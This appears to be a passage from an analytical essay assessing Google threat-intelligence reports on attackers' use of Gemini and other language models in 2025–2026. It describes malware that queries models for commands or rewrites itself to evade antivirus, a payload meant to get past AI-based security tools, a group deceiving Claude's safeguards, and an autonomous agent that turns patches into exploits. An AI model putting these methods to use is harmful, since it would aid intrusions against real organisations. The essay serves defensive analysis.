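| Malware | What the AI component does | Status in November 2025 |
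|---|---|---|
| PROMPTSTEAL | Asks a model for commands that collect documents and system information | In use |
| QUIETVAULT | Uses AI tools already on the victim's computer to search for passwords and other secrets | In use |
| FRUITSHELL | Carries text meant to get past AI-based security software | In use |
| PROMPTFLUX | Asks Gemini to rewrite its code so that antivirus software won't recognise it | Experimental |
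| PROMPTLOCK | Gets a model to write scripts that search, steal and encrypt files | Experimental |

PROMPTSTEAL bears most directly on the January report because a state-backed group, Russia's APT28, used it against Ukraine. The malware posed as an image generator. While victims answered questions about the image they wanted, it sent requests to a version of Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, through the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. The malware ran whatever commands the model returned and sent the collected data to the attackers. GTIG said this was the first time it had seen malware query a language model in a live operation.

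The method was new, but spies have used malware to collect documents for decades. APT28 could have written the commands into the program. Requesting them from a model may help the malware avoid detection, since the commands can vary, but the malware stops working if Hugging Face cuts off its access. GTIG did not describe any theft that required the model.

PROMPTFLUX is even weaker evidence. Its developer had switched off the self-rewriting function in samples GTIG examined, and GTIG said the malware could not yet compromise a device or network. GTIG did not attribute it to any group, though the file names resembled those that financially motivated criminals use. Google disabled the accounts and other assets behind it.

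In February 2026, GTIG said it had still not seen state-backed hackers or influence operators achieve breakthrough capabilities that fundamentally changed the threat. This is compatible with the November report if a technique can be novel without being a breakthrough. But GTIG has not said what would count as a breakthrough, so outsiders can't tell how much would have to change before it changed its assessment.

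The clearest challenge to "not a game changer" came in May 2026, when GTIG reported a zero-day exploit that it believed criminals had developed with AI, though apparently not with Gemini. SiliconANGLE called it the first confirmed case of criminals building a working zero-day exploit this way. Skilled hackers were finding zero-days long before language models existed, but the ability may well have been new to these criminals, and GTIG's January 2025 report had described nothing comparable.

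Zero-day attacks have also become more common. Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, reports that Google counted 22 exploited zero-days in August 2026, up from 11 per month earlier in the year and an average of eight per month in 2025. AI probably contributed, but the count doesn't separate flaws that attackers found with AI from the rest, and August may have been an unusual month. Investigators with better tools could also be catching attacks they would once have missed.

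### "The defenders are still ahead"

Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, drew the most optimistic conclusion from the findings. In Google's companion post, he wrote that attackers could use generative AI to accelerate and amplify attacks but had not yet used it to develop novel capabilities. He summed this up as "the defenders are still ahead — for now."

The second claim doesn't follow from the first. Attackers can be ahead without new capabilities if their old ones still work. Walker's own post gives examples, including hackers infiltrating American telecommunications networks, energy grids and water plants, and Salt Typhoon and Volt Typhoon, two Chinese hacking campaigns against American networks. GTIG's findings support the narrower claim that AI had not yet given attackers an obvious new advantage.

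Walker went on to ask the US government for three things:

1. Trade and export policies that would help American companies build data centres around the world and outcompete Chinese rivals.
2. Faster government procurement of AI, cloud computing and similar technology.
3. Closer cooperation between companies and government on cyber defence.

The request for cooperation is most closely connected to GTIG's work, since a company that spots a hacking group in its logs can warn the group's targets. The other two requests may be good policy, but a study of what hackers typed into Gemini provides little evidence for them. Google would also have benefited commercially from both.

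Caleb Withers, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, another think tank, told VOA that, by default, people should expect AI tools to be about equally useful to attackers and defenders. If an attacker can use a tool to find a flaw, a defender can use it to find and fix the same flaw. Segal was less hopeful, saying that defence had always been hard and that he suspected AI wouldn't solve that problem any more than earlier technology had.

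Some evidence supports Withers's view. In November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) said that Big Sleep, a Google AI agent that searches for software flaws, had helped find a flaw that attackers were about to use, and that GTIG had stopped the attack before it began.

But finding a flaw first is not always enough. Riley (2026), in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*, describes two flaws in PaperCut, software that manages office printers, that attackers exploited as zero-days in late August 2026, before they were disclosed. Within a day of the disclosure, security researchers and the firm Huntress Labs had used language models to build working exploits, which can help defenders understand and detect an attack. Four days after the disclosure, the security company GreyNoise tracked a campaign that went on to hit hundreds of organisations, probably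 with exploits the attackers had built using language models. In one intrusion, the attackers gained administrator control of the network within minutes.

Attackers and defenders both had the tools, and researchers had working exploits within a day, but the attackers still found hundreds of vulnerable organisations. One researcher can study a flaw on everyone's behalf, but each organisation has to protect its own servers, and an attacker need only find those that are slow to do so. Withers may be right about finding flaws even if attackers keep an advantage in the days after disclosure.

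Alex Delamotte, a researcher at SentinelLabs, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, questioned how much the refusals mattered. She told TechTarget that GTIG's findings matched what she and other researchers had seen, but that hackers were readily using models to write code that was "not inherently malicious". Her example was a Chinese group that got code from Gemini for reading Windows event logs, which record logins and other activity on a computer. She compared this to red teams, who test an organisation's security by attacking it with permission, saving time by building on open-source code.

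Delamotte's objection has held up well, because the dual-use problem she described does not depend on any particular model or jailbreak.

A case involving Anthropic's model Claude gave further reason to doubt that safeguards were restraining state hackers. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude in an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations, after misrepresenting its purpose to get past the safeguards. The group broke into a small number of the organisations. Axios' *The age of AI-powered cyberattacks is here* (2025) reported that Anthropic said this was the first documented fully automated cyberattack. "Fully" is too strong, since people chose the targets and made several of the main decisions, although Claude did most of the work between those steps.

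The Claude case shows that a state-backed group could get a leading commercial model to carry out much of a real intrusion within a year of Google's report. It is not direct evidence about Gemini, whose safeguards are different. Anthropic detected the campaign and shut it down, so a company's monitoring of its own platform was useful even after the model's refusals had failed.

### "We shouldn't get complacent"

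Other commentators were more concerned about the gains hackers had already made. Slashdot's *Chinese and Iranian Hackers Are Using US AI Products To Bolster Cyberattacks* quoted the *Wall Street Journal* as saying that foreign hackers were using AI to bolster attacks on American and other targets. In *Google's Gemini is helping hackers work faster but hasn't unlocked new attacks*, Lazzaro (2025) accepted that GTIG had found no unprecedented methods but warned against complacency. She compared AI to cloud computing, which had greatly expanded the ways hackers could attack, and thought AI would probably be even more transformative.

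The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, applied similar reasoning to influence operations in *America's Adversaries Use AI for Malign Influence, But Not to Great Effect* (2025). It saw the weak results so far as a chance for the United States to prepare before its adversaries improved.

GTIG had already written in its January report that current language models "on their own" were unlikely to give attackers breakthrough capabilities, and that it expected the threat to change as attackers adopted new models and agentic systems, which can carry out a series of steps with little supervision.

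By September 2026, that had started to happen. SiliconANGLE reported that attackers, probably criminals after money, had broken into an organisation's cloud systems and used AI agents there to compromise thousands of credentials in under six hours. They had built the system from an AI coding chatbot, a prompt and a set of written instructions. The agents fixed their own errors and switched between internet addresses without an operator. But GTIG said at the time that it had not seen attackers use a fully autonomous attack system against real targets.

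That had changed two months later, when Google Threat Intelligence Group published *Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold* on 16 November 2026. Its main example was exploit_agent, a system that investigators found on a server its operators had left exposed. As Otto and Riley describe it, the system monitored popular web software for security patches. It compared the code before and after each patch to identify the flaw it fixed, then wrote an exploit and ran it automatically. Victims who had not installed the patch were still vulnerable.

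Security professionals call a publicly known flaw an n-day, in contrast to a zero-day. GTIG thinks attackers may find it more efficient to use language models on n-days, because the patch narrows down where to look. If attackers work faster, everyone else has less time to install the update.

In a statement quoted in *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'* (Matthews, 2026), GTIG's chief analyst, John Hultquist, said most attackers were not using groundbreaking new methods and were still going after "known, unfixed issues, just with much greater speed and scale". The January 2025 report had also said that AI let attackers move faster and at higher volume without enabling disruptive change. But in 2024 attackers moved faster because a person got a script or a translation sooner, whereas exploit_agent removed the person from most of the process, so the number of attacks depended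 less on how many skilled people a group had.

This is strong support for Lazzaro's warning. It also shows why "no new methods" was never a good reason to relax.

The November findings still warrant caution. Matthews noted that Google did not disclose how many organisations exploit_agent had successfully attacked, and that some AI-generated exploits failed. Investigators found stolen data on the server, but some of it could have come from separate scripts they also found, which were for guessing passwords and installing webshells, small programs that let an attacker control a web server remotely. Otto reports another case in which hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days of patches for two flaws in PHP, a programming language for websites. Most did not work, and AI had probably written them.

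Press accounts also differ on how autonomous the attacks were. Otto quotes Google as saying that attackers had automated the discovery and exploitation of flaws "without a human in the loop for the first time". Mancini (2026) reported in The Hill that Google had placed the threat at "Stage 5", in which AI models carry out several stages of an attack with at least one human operator involved. Both accounts may be true, since someone had to set up exploit_agent and supply its keys to the models, but it could then select flaws and attack without further direction.

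Google's commercial interests had changed too. In January 2025, a reassuring report helped Google sell Gemini. In November 2026, *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026) promoted Google's AI Threat Defense product alongside the new findings, so Google benefited commercially from alarming results. That doesn't make either report wrong, but the cases they describe are better evidence than a phrase such as "the era of autonomous attacks has arrived".

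Most of these cases also involve a different kind of attacker. The January report focused on government-backed hackers, while criminals were apparently behind the September credential thefts and the May zero-day. Otto reported that Google linked exploit_agent to Russian speakers because of comments in its code but did not name a group or state. Hultquist told CyberScoop that AI agents would, on average, help smaller criminal groups more than state-backed hackers. Spies usually want to stay hidden, and automated attacks tend to leave obvious traces.

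A commentary in Lawfare, a website about national security and law, discussed SilkParasite, a state-linked espionage group that the security firm Bitdefender had investigated. The author considered it the first compelling example of a competent espionage group building AI into its working practices. SilkParasite developed malware in the same disciplined way as before but produced more of it, so that the discovery of one type would do less damage to its operations. Publishing a group's malware, one of the main things that threat intelligence teams do, used to set the group back significantly. It becomes less effective if AI lets the group replace that malware quickly.

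### What the later reports found about Gemini

Most of the striking cases since January 2025 involved models other than Gemini, or models that press accounts did not identify, and Google's findings about Gemini changed less. Exploit_agent used several leading commercial models and some running locally, but neither Otto nor Riley names them, so it is unclear from their articles whether Gemini was one.

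Tom's Hardware overstated how much GTIG's findings had changed since January 2025. Its article on a later GTIG report called Gemini a core component of state-sponsored hackers' attacks and said that Google "now" said they used AI in every part of the process. GTIG had already found in January 2025 that such hackers used Gemini in several phases of an attack, so the later finding extended an earlier one.

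In November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) repeatedly described hackers' use of Gemini as "productivity vs. novel capabilities", the same conclusion as in its January report. Two of its examples fit that description poorly. A suspected Chinese group used Gemini for help with systems it did not know well, including cloud infrastructure and Kubernetes, which manages programs across many computers. The Iranian group TEMP.Zagros used Gemini for research while moving from public hacking tools to its own malware, a change GTIG called "an evolution in the group's capability".

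Neither group did anything new to the field, so GTIG's conclusion is defensible. But if Gemini helped the Chinese group break into systems it could not otherwise have handled, then Gemini made that group more capable. It is unclear how much of TEMP.Zagros's improvement came from Gemini and how much from the group's own programmers.

APT42, the Iranian group that had used Gemini for phishing in 2024, also became more ambitious. It tried to build an agent that would answer plain-language questions about large collections of personal data, such as who owned a phone number or where someone had travelled. Such an agent could be very useful to an intelligence service that already has the data. GTIG described only an attempt and did not say that the agent worked. Google disabled the accounts.

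In another unfinished project from the September 2026 report, a suspected Chinese espionage group used Gemini to design a system that would carry out the early steps of an intrusion by itself, according to SiliconANGLE. The group tried to build the system but never finished it, and Google disabled the assets involved. SiliconANGLE did not report whether Gemini refused to help, the design was poor, or Google stepped in before the group could finish, so the failure can't be credited to the safeguards alone.

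Influence operators may have gone further. As of November 2025, GTIG had not found that the articles they produced with Gemini were circulating, and had no evidence that their attempts to automate their work had succeeded. A year later, Riley reported that a commercial contractor was using Gemini's programming interface to help build a platform designed to run more than 100,000 social media accounts. The January 2025 study had excluded requests made through that interface.
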